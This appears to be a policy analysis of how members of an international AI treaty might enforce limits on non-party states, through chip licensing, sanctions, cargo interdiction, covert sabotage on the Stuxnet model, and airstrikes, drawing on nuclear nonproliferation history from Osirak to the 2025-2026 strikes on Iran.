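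A chip that needed a periodic license would be a much stronger tool. It would work for a set time or number of operations, then stop until it received a new license signed with a key held by the supplier or a group of governments. If a non-party seized or smuggled such chips, members could shut down the cluster by withholding new licenses.

Well-secured controls on chips aren't ready yet. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be possible in months. That estimate assumes a state that tampers in secret because it fears the consequences of being caught. A non-party already under sanctions would have less to fear and could take the chips apart openly, so the controls might have to be even tougher. They also wouldn't affect existing chips unless engineers could retrofit them, and a non-party would be very unlikely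 to hand over its chips for that.

Buyers might also refuse chips with such controls. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. A government that could buy from Huawei instead would have good reason to, so this is another way the design depends on China's cooperation.

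### Miller's hidden successes

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programs but have not halted programs already under way. Counting only the cases in which governments imposed sanctions makes them look like a failure and, Miller argues, misses most of their effect. By the late 1970s, Congress had made the threat of sanctions believable by writing it into law, and the United States had begun to carry it out regularly.

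The governments that end up under sanctions are mostly those that expected to withstand them, so counting only imposed sanctions understates how often the threat works. Suppose ten governments consider building a nuclear bomb. Nine drop the idea because they don't want to lose American trade and aid, and the tenth goes ahead and continues under sanctions. The count would be one failure and no successes, although the threat had worked nine times out of ten.

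Nicholas Miller of Brown University set out to explain why nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the decades that followed. His thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), finds that countries that relied on American support were less likely to seek a bomb once the US sanctions policy was in place. A threat of sanctions could also stop an existing program if the government depended on Washington and had underestimated the risk of being sanctioned. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up programs they had started.

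These states also relied on American protection, which may have reduced their desire for a bomb as much as the threat of sanctions did. The threat also has to hold when the government making it has other priorities. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program in 1979, then resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan built the bomb.

For an AI treaty, Miller's results support penalties that members announce early and apply automatically. The United States and China together would have far more leverage than the United States had alone, since few countries could do without both. But the same selection would occur, because a government that still refused to join under pressure from both would probably be unlikely to give in to sanctions.

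### North Korea and Iran

North Korea had little trade except with China, so sanctions depended on China's cooperation. By the end of 2017, after six nuclear tests, the UN Security Council had banned North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped imports of refined oil. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney argues that these sanctions never reached their full force. Russia and China blocked new sanctions in the Council and enforced the existing ones laxly at the border. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them.

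SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that North Korea now has 60 warheads, twice as many as in 2023 (reported in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*). In April 2026, the UN's political affairs chief was still urging governments to observe the sanctions (UN Geneva, 2026).

Iran had more to lose, because it sold oil to many countries and needed foreign banks to collect the money. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying its oil, and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Its nuclear program still grew, reaching about 19,000 centrifuges in 2013. That year Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium. In return, the other governments lifted many sanctions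 and accepted some enrichment in Iran, which the United States had long opposed.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book treats the withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party.

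Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions in September 2025, three months after American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. This time Russia and China opposed the move as invalid, and China kept buying most of Iran's oil exports. Iran also had little reason to trust a new offer of relief. In November it ended an inspection arrangement it had made with the International Atomic Energy Agency two months earlier.

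### What members could offer

A government under sanctions has to believe that they will end if it complies. Suppose sanctions do it 10 units of harm and its AI project is worth 6. It should give up the project only if it thinks the chance of lasting relief is above 60%. If treaty members also give it a benefit worth 2 units up front, the threshold falls to 40%. In general, complying is better when *p* is above (6 − *B*)/10, where *p* is the chance of lasting relief and *B* is the value of the up-front benefit. Up-front benefits therefore matter most when trust is low, as it has been between Iran and the United States since 2018.

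Miller (2019) recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, with government credit for exporters and clear rules on what business is legal. He also recommends putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, even if that sometimes means lifting unrelated sanctions. A coalition that followed this advice to get an AI cluster closed might have to stop pressing the host government over human rights or a border conflict, and many of its members would find that hard to accept.

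Computing time in members' data centers would suit this purpose, because members could provide it immediately and withdraw it if the state resumed its project. But the state might not want its hospitals and businesses to depend on a service that members could withdraw. Access to approved AI models would have the same drawback unless the state could run them on its own monitored chips.

Security guarantees are valuable only if the recipient believes them, and a leader who wanted ASI for protection would know what happened to Ukraine and Libya. South Korea had American troops on its territory, but Ukraine had only written assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned its weapons programs in 2003, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow its government.

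Miller's evidence suggests that sanctions can work without new inducements if the threat comes early and the target already has something to lose. South Korea and Taiwan complied to keep American support they already had. Iran's nuclear program, by contrast, was well under way, and the deal that limited it required large concessions as well as severe sanctions. A coalition that provided no benefits to a state outside the treaty would have little it could threaten to withdraw.

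### When the measures are lawful

A state may generally choose its trading partners. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the American embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervention but did break a friendship treaty between the two countries. A member would therefore have to check what it had already promised the non-party before imposing sanctions.

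| Measure | Usual legal position |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or rent out computing time | Lawful unless a trade agreement forbids it |
| Visa bans | Lawful, with exceptions such as diplomats traveling to the UN |
| Freezing a private company's assets | Depends on domestic law and any investment treaty |
| Freezing a central bank's reserves | Disputed, because such property normally has immunity from foreign courts |
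| Secondary sanctions | Disputed, because they regulate foreigners' conduct abroad |

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export bans but make an exception for essential security interests. The United States says each government may decide for itself when the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, holding that it could review whether there was a war or "other emergency in international relations". To justify a chip ban under the exception, members would have to argue that a data center under construction was such an emergency.

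If a measure breaks an obligation to the target state, the treaty member can try to justify it as a countermeasure. But countermeasures are allowed only in response to a prior breach, and a state that never joined the treaty can't have breached it. Members would need to show that the state had violated some other duty, perhaps the duty of every state not to let its territory be used to cause serious harm to others. No court has applied that duty to AI training, and the harm would not yet have happened. A countermeasure must also be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, so freezing a shipment of chips could qualify but destroying it probably would not.

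Governments have argued for decades about sanctions that the UN Security Council has not approved. The United States and the European Union regard them as lawful, while China, Russia and many developing countries reject them, and the UN General Assembly regularly condemns unilateral coercive measures. Even American allies resist secondary sanctions, and since 1996 an EU law has forbidden European companies to comply with some of them. If a coalition led by the United States and China imposed sanctions without the Council's approval, China would be using the kind of measure it has long called illegal. A Security Council resolution would avoid most of these arguments, because the Council can bind every state.

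### Stopping chips on the way

A government can search cargo in its own ports. On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies may stop it. The exceptions include pirate ships and ships without a nationality, but not ships carrying weapons or computer chips. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San* and found North Korean Scud missiles on their way to Yemen. The United States decided that it had no legal right to keep them, and the ship completed its delivery.

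The following year Washington launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which governments cooperate to stop weapons shipments under existing law. Panama, Liberia and several other countries with large shipping registers have since agreed to procedures that let the United States board their ships quickly. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert it to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Members of an AI treaty could likewise consent in advance to searches of their own ships for undeclared chips. They would still need a non-party's permission to board ships flying its flag.

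Smugglers may not need ships, because a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and large cargo planes could deliver 100,000 chips in fewer than twenty flights. Members could close their airspace to such flights or order a plane crossing it to land, but international law forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Members could do very little about a route that avoided their airspace, so their best chance to stop the chips would be at the factory or the departure airport.

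## What did Stuxnet show about covert sabotage?

If a non-party already had the chips for its cluster, treaty members might try to damage the cluster secretly before considering an open attack. The best-documented precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Researchers still disagree about whether it slowed Iran's nuclear program much, or at all.

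### The operation

The United States and Israel reportedly ran the operation together under the code name Olympic Games, but neither government has acknowledged it. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists, especially David Sanger of the New York Times, who named both countries in June 2012. Fidler (2012), a law professor, wrote that Sanger had confirmed what many people suspected. According to Sanger, the operation began under President George W. Bush and continued under President Obama.

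*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) summarizes the reported motives for Stuxnet. Washington feared that Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz would lead to a bomb, and Israel was pressing for an airstrike. President Bush did not want to support an Israeli attack or rely on talks that might fail, so he asked for a third option. After several years of planning, the attackers got the worm into the plant's control system. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators saw normal readings. The plant's managers blamed human error for the breakdowns.

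The worm also spread to computers outside the plant, and a small security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. By September the press was reporting that Iran seemed to be the target. In December, Kerr, Rollins and Theohary (2010) still told the US Congress in *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* that the target was unknown. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had by then admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

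### What inspectors recorded

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz throughout the attack, and their quarterly reports are the best evidence of the damage. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used these reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That is about 12% of the 8,692 installed at the plant in November 2009.

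Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% could fail in a year, or about 870 at a plant of that size. Iran therefore seems to have had more than a year's worth of failures in a few months. Albright and colleagues considered whether a badly made batch could explain this, but found it strange that defective machines would have lasted so long before failing. They concluded that Stuxnet was a reasonable but unproven explanation.

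Iran increased its production of low-enriched uranium from 80 to 120 kilograms a month during the Stuxnet attack, according to IAEA figures cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Low-enriched uranium is reactor fuel, but a state can enrich it further for a bomb. Iran's stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that output had reached about 150 kilograms a month, but that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to produce it.

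### How much time did it gain?

Nobody knows how much uranium Iran would have enriched without Stuxnet, so estimates of the delay vary widely. The security company Kaspersky Lab thought Iran might have lost five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* Lewis (2020) repeats an estimate of a year and a half to two years. Rebecca Slayton, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), puts it at under three months. She also thinks the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, mainly because they needed a lot of intelligence about the plant.

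Albright and colleagues made the best case that Stuxnet had a significant effect in a February 2011 update, which the Iran Times quotes. They thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had already deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to routine failures, which on those figures left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 machines, equal to between a fifth and a half of that reserve. But Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013, so either the estimate was too low or Iran found more materials. Even Albright and colleagues said in the update that Stuxnet had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium.

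The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), concluded that at best the worm caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself." He disputed the popular idea that cyberattacks favor weak states over strong ones, because the attack was so complex that few states could have carried it out. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay added that secrecy limited what the attackers could attempt. They made the plant less efficient rather than causing a sudden breakdown, which would have done more damage but been easier to notice.

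Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. According to her evidence, which Hopkins quotes in *Stuxnet virus may have actually helped the Iranian nuclear program*, the number of operating centrifuges fell by more than 300 between May and August 2009, but the number being installed grew by almost twice that. She thought the attack came too early, because Iran was not about to build a bomb. The attack also made Iran more careful about security, and Iran could make progress with less attention from abroad because people believed its program had suffered a major setback.

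Barzashka's figures are good evidence against a long delay, but they can't rule out a short one. She acknowledges that Iran might have expanded even faster without the worm. Her point about security is more convincing. According to Lindsay, Iran had left default passwords in place and had not fixed publicly known flaws. Once Stuxnet came to light, security experts around the world analyzed it and supplied fixes for free. The attackers had spent years preparing a tool that depended on secrecy, and they could not expect it to work again.

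The operation may still have been worth it to Washington, because one aim was to keep Israel from bombing Iran. Israel did not bomb Natanz in those years, and no open war followed. But outsiders can't tell how much Stuxnet influenced Israel's decision.

### Spread, retaliation and later sabotage

Stuxnet infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, although it did little harm to most of them. Albright and colleagues warned that a hostile government could adapt the code to attack a power grid. The Cato Institute blames Stuxnet for provoking Iran's later cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Stuxnet may have contributed, but the 2012 sanctions on Iran's oil exports gave Iran another reason to attack.

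Stuxnet is only one case, and Brandon Valeriano, in an ISSF review of Slayton's work, considers it a likely outlier. Two later incidents at Natanz allow some comparison, though both involved explosions. In July 2020 a blast and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges (The Intercept, 2021). In April 2021 another explosion cut the power. A report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, covered by JNS, estimated that this second explosion took about 5,000 centrifuges offline and set Iran back by almost two months. Within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% and install 1,000 more advanced centrifuges.

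The 2021 explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, disabled about five times as many machines as Stuxnet destroyed. The estimated delay was still only weeks, and Iran responded by enriching uranium closer to weapons grade.

### Would it work against an AI cluster?

An AI developer could probably recover from a similar attack faster than Iran did. Centrifuges are specialized machines, and sanctions made their parts scarce. A training run exists mostly as data, so the developer could restart it from a saved copy, at the same data center or another one. It would lose only the work done since that copy was saved and the time needed for repairs. If the interference went unnoticed for weeks, the developer could lose those weeks too.

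Even permanent hardware damage on the scale of Stuxnet would make little difference. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s lost 12% of its chips, it would need about 26 days to perform 10^26 operations instead of 23. The closest parallel to Natanz is a small state with a single cluster and no way to buy replacement chips. Sabotage and chip denial would reinforce each other there, but treaty members would still have to destroy far more than 12% of the chips to stop the project.

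Better algorithms would also make up for some of the lost time. Suppose a state with 10,000 H100s is about to begin a training run of 234 days, and sabotage delays the start by a year. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds in that year, the run will take 78 days, and the state will finish 209 days late instead of 365.

Sabotage could also come too late. The attackers spent years preparing Stuxnet, whereas xAI built a cluster of 100,000 chips in about four months. A coalition would have to start preparing before it knew much about the cluster's purpose. If it waited until training had finished, the owner could already have copied the model elsewhere, and damaging the cluster would not destroy the copies. Stuxnet likewise broke centrifuges but left Iran with the uranium it had already enriched.

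Aanonsen describes a debate about whether cyber operations can overcome such limits. Lennart Maschmeyer argues that an operation that gains in speed, intensity or control tends to lose in the other two, and he later added secrecy to the list. Members facing a short training run would want all four, since they would need to stop it quickly without affecting hospitals or starting a war. Jason Healey answers that states have mostly held back because the stakes were low, and that repeated operations could have a larger combined effect. Fear of ASI would raise the stakes, but members would still need an operation that worked in the time available.

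Covert sabotage is also a poor deterrent. While the managers at Natanz blamed human error, Iran's leaders had no reason to see the broken centrifuges as a warning. Lindsay points out that most cyber weapons are useless for making threats, because a government that reveals one lets the target fix the weakness. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, covert sabotage is an early step on the escalation ladder, but the target can't respond to sabotage it hasn't noticed.

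Discovering sabotage could slow a project further, because a developer that suspected it might waste time investigating ordinary faults and distrusting its own staff. Albright and colleagues wrote that Stuxnet had "rattled" the Iranians, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). But Iran roughly doubled its number of centrifuges after it learned of the worm, which suggests that discovery might not persuade a determined government to stop.

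### When does a cyberattack count as force?

The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other, whether with a missile or a computer. Lawyers usually judge whether an operation counts as force by its effects. The Tallinn Manual, which experts wrote for NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia, treats an operation that injures people or damages objects as a use of force. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force, and that it was probably illegal. They disagreed on whether it was also an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to use force in self-defense.

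The law is less clear when an operation causes serious disruption but no physical damage. According to CCDCOE's online guide *Use of force*, Italy and some other states leave open whether interrupting essential services could count as force. In June 2025, for example, during the war between Israel and Iran, a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah, and customers had trouble reaching their accounts. Many researchers link the group to Israel, which has not confirmed it. Deleting a half-trained model would raise the same legal question, but a research cluster would be harder than a bank to describe as an essential service.

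| Operation against a cluster | Is it a use of force? | Could it break another rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files to learn what the owner is training | No | Disputed, since no general rule bans spying |
| Deleting a model or stopping a run without damaging equipment | Disputed | Probably, as intervention or a breach of sovereignty |
| Destroying chips or cooling equipment | Yes, by the Tallinn experts' test | Yes |

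States also disagree about what the victim may do. Most commentators think only a grave use of force counts as an armed attack, which the victim may answer with force in self-defense. The United States has long argued that any illegal use of force is enough, as CCDCOE's *Self defence* explains. If the United States, as a treaty member, secretly destroyed chips in a non-party state without a legal justification, that state could cite the American view to defend a military response.

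### Intervention and sovereignty

Sabotage that falls short of force can still be unlawful intervention, which means coercing a state over a matter it has the right to decide for itself. A state outside the treaty would say its AI policy is such a matter, because it never accepted the treaty's limits. Members could answer that ASI would endanger everyone and so isn't a purely domestic concern. It's also debatable whether sabotage can coerce a government that doesn't know about it.

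States also disagree about whether a cyber operation can be illegal just because it violates another state's sovereignty. France says that breaking into its systems, or causing effects on its territory, may violate its sovereignty. Britain does not think sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. The American position is less definite. In a 2016 speech cited by Visek (2024) in *International Law and Cyberspace*, the State Department's legal adviser said that remote operations on another state's devices are not automatically unlawful, particularly if they have little or no effect. On the British view, treaty members could lawfully do more to a foreign cluster than France would accept.

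More governments are publishing their positions on cyber law. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* covers 2025 statements by Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea. According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the EU told the first full session of a new UN cybersecurity forum in July 2026 that over 100 states had set out their views, alone or jointly. Much of that total comes from two joint texts, by the African Union's 55 members and the EU's 27. Joint texts tend to be general, so little can be inferred from the total about how much states agree on difficult cases.

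China accepts that the UN Charter applies to cyber operations, but EU Cyber Direct, a European research project, describes it as reluctant to say exactly how. It is firmer about sovereignty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced a position paper for the July session that called for respect for "digital sovereignty" as well as the "cyber sovereignty" China already promoted. If China helped lead an AI treaty, it would have to reconcile that principle with secretly damaging another country's computers. It might prefer to let the United States carry out the sabotage and say nothing, which MIRI's drafts would allow.

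## What did bombing nuclear facilities achieve?

Governments that have bombed nuclear facilities to stop a weapons program have usually destroyed the buildings. Stopping the program was harder, and depended largely on whether the targeted state could rebuild secretly. Most of the evidence comes from Iraq in 1981 and the 1990s, Syria in 2007, and Iran since June 2025.

### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted IAEA inspectors, but Israel expected Saddam Hussein to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs.

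People who call the Osirak raid a success point out that Saddam Hussein never got a bomb. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes a passage crediting the raid with ending his nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out." Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later ran Israeli military intelligence, claimed more narrowly that the Iraqi and Syrian programs never fully resumed after Israel bombed them. On this view, if Iraq had kept a working reactor, it might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and inspections would not have prevented this. Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector who resigned after the raid, told the US Senate that Iraq could have made plutonium between inspectors' visits and hidden the evidence.

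Iraq kept trying, however. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* counters Yadlin by citing the extensive program that UN inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concluded that the raid triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, enriching uranium at home instead of making plutonium in an imported reactor. The new program was very inefficient, but after a decade Iraq was close to having a nuclear weapon.

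Her evidence includes Iraqi material that became available only after the 2003 invasion. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes her findings on the years before the raid: the program was drifting, political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best," and Osirak was poorly designed for making one. Three months after the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar took charge of the enrichment work. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said the program grew from 400 people to 7,000. Hamza isn't a very reliable witness, because other Iraqi scientists dispute much of his account, but the program clearly grew a lot.

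Critics of Israel's raid on Osirak think that without it, French technicians would have worked at the Iraqi reactor and inspectors would have visited regularly. Someone would probably have noticed an attempt to divert material, and France could then have cut off the fuel.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid. Iraqi sources can show what he ordered after it, but not what he would have ordered without it. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which might have been reason enough for him to start a weapons program eventually.

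An example with made-up numbers shows how both sides can cite the same history as support. Suppose that Iraq, left alone, had a 30% chance of deciding to build a bomb and would have needed five years. Suppose also that the raid made Iraq certain to try, but meant it would need ten years. Under these assumptions, the raid lowered the chance of an Iraqi bomb from 30% to zero between the fifth and tenth years, but raised it from 30% to 100% after that. The Gulf War began in the tenth year, so the raid may have worked only because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which Israel couldn't have predicted in 1981.

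### Al-Kibar, 2007

Al-Kibar, a secret reactor in the Syrian desert, is the strongest example in favor of bombing. Israeli jets destroyed it on September 6, 2007, before it began operating. Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has reported any sign that it tried to build another.

Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could say that the planes had hit nothing important. This probably made it easier for him not to respond. Article XII of MIRI's drafts requires a public statement, which would make it harder to keep an attack quiet.

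The United States had itself declined to bomb the reactor after seeing the intelligence. American officials said in 2008 that they were highly confident the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush later gave this doubt as a reason for refusing. Treaty members could easily have the same doubt about what an AI cluster is for.

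It took 19 years to prove that the building bombed in Syria was a nuclear reactor. Syria cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building, and in 2011 the IAEA could conclude only that the old one was very likely a reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). After Assad fell in late 2024, the new government let inspectors see what they needed. They visited in August 2026. Excavation at the site had uncovered the reactor's cooling system, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, then said that the reactor had been almost complete and was of a type that makes weapons material very efficiently, but that the Assad government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA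 chief says*).

The inspectors also found that the bombing had missed about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods that Syria had made itself (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Syria had hidden the fuel plant as well as the reactor. Britain told the IAEA board that the origin of the uranium was still unresolved (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

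The fuel was of little use without a reactor, and Syria apparently couldn't replace the one it had lost. North Korea had reportedly built the reactor (AP, *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*), and after 2007 any new North Korean project in Syria would have attracted a lot of attention. Civil war broke out in 2011. The raid looks like a success, though Syria's isolation and the war may have done as much to prevent rebuilding as fear of another attack.

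### Iraq from 1991 to 1998

During the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces bombed the Iraqi nuclear sites they knew about, but these were a small part of the program. The target list included only two nuclear sites when the bombing began, according to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, a study for the US Air Force. Inspectors eventually discovered more than twenty.

The inspectors did most of the dismantling. Under the ceasefire terms, Iraq had to declare its weapons programs and let the IAEA and a UN commission remove or destroy them. Iraq resisted. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying enrichment equipment, and that September they trapped an inspection team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days in a dispute over documents. Even so, by early 1994 the inspectors had removed all the weapons-usable uranium they knew of, and in 1997 the IAEA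 reported no sign that Iraq could produce a significant amount more.

The inspectors' achievement is hard to separate from the use of force. Iraq admitted them because it had lost a war, and it remained under severe sanctions and a threat of further attacks. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at a factory near Baghdad that had made parts for the nuclear program, partly to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. But bombing alone would have left most of the program in place, because the attackers didn't know where it was.

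In December 1998, after Iraq had largely stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors, the United States and Britain bombed about a hundred targets over four days in Operation Desert Fox. Scher and colleagues cite this as an example of states using force against dangerous programs, but it is a weak precedent for stopping a nuclear program because Iraq no longer had one. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. During that time, American intelligence agencies wrongly came to believe that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, and this error helped lead to the 2003 invasion.

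### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Iran's program was larger and better protected than Iraq's or Syria's, and Iran ran it mostly without foreign help. Israel attacked it from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States bombed three sites on June 22. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material: the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, two enrichment plants at Natanz, and four plants at Isfahan that processed uranium or made fuel. The attackers also hit an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Another 13 declared facilities were unharmed.

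Israel also killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended the fighting.

The strikes did severe physical damage. In September 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That is about 22 times the number the institute estimated Stuxnet had knocked out at Natanz. The institute saw no way for Iran to produce weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants.

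Estimates of the delay varied much more:

| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 24, 2025 (leaked) | US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a preliminary report | A few months |
| June 25, 2025 | CIA director John Ratcliffe | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| June 25, 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |
| Late June 2025 | Rafael Grossi of the IAEA | Some enrichment could resume within months |
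| July 2, 2025 | US Department of Defense | One to two years, probably closer to two |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Grossi was talking about restarting a few groups of centrifuges and Ratcliffe about rebuilding whole facilities. Iran could have needed only months to start enriching again on a small scale, but years to replace what it lost. The estimates were made within about ten days of the attack, before anyone could inspect the damage, and came mostly from governments that had carried it out.

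Nobody outside Iran knew how many centrifuges it had elsewhere, either. Since February 2021, the IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them. Five months after the strikes, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* named the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a place where Iran might rebuild. Work there was continuing, though this didn't show that Iran had begun to enrich again.

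### The missing uranium

The strikes did not remove Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,875 kilograms when the attacks began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade, and the IAEA considers the 440.9 kilograms enough for ten bombs if enriched further. So even a small surviving enrichment plant could be dangerous.

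The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had already taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials. Iran didn't explain what they were. Much of the highly enriched uranium had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security described the tunnels in late 2025 as heavily damaged, but The Express Tribune (2026) reported in February that they appeared to have survived, and that the IAEA and Western governments believed much of the uranium was intact. Both could be right if the bombs collapsed the entrances but not the chambers inside. The IAEA told Iran the same month that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The vehicles might have been there for anything from repairs to removing uranium.

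On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran says the plant also came under attack.

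Inspectors' access got worse in stages. The IAEA withdrew its staff for safety reasons by the end of June 2025, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in September set out procedures for new inspections, but Iran ended it on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding that Iran account for its uranium. By then Britain, France and Germany had also brought back UN sanctions, so the strikes were not the only reason Iran stopped cooperating. Iran had restricted inspections for years before June 2025, but the IAEA had still been able to verify almost all the uranium enriched to 60%.

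### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. Nuclear sites were only some of the targets. Satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr power reactor, and the heavy water plant at Khondab, which the IAEA described as severely damaged. The war spread beyond nuclear and military sites, and Iran's targets included data centers in the Gulf.

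Fighting on this scale began only eight months after the June strikes, which suggests that neither attacking government thought the first campaign had settled the matter. It doesn't prove that the June strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by only eight months, because the war had other causes and Iran had not built a bomb.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed on an initial deal to end the war. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. By early September, however, Hürriyet Daily News was reporting that the two countries had exchanged strikes again.

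On September 9 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto a Council resolution, so the Arms Control Association considers the Council unlikely to act (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said that the attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. Four Western governments replied in a joint statement that the IAEA saw no technical or safety reason for keeping inspectors out (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

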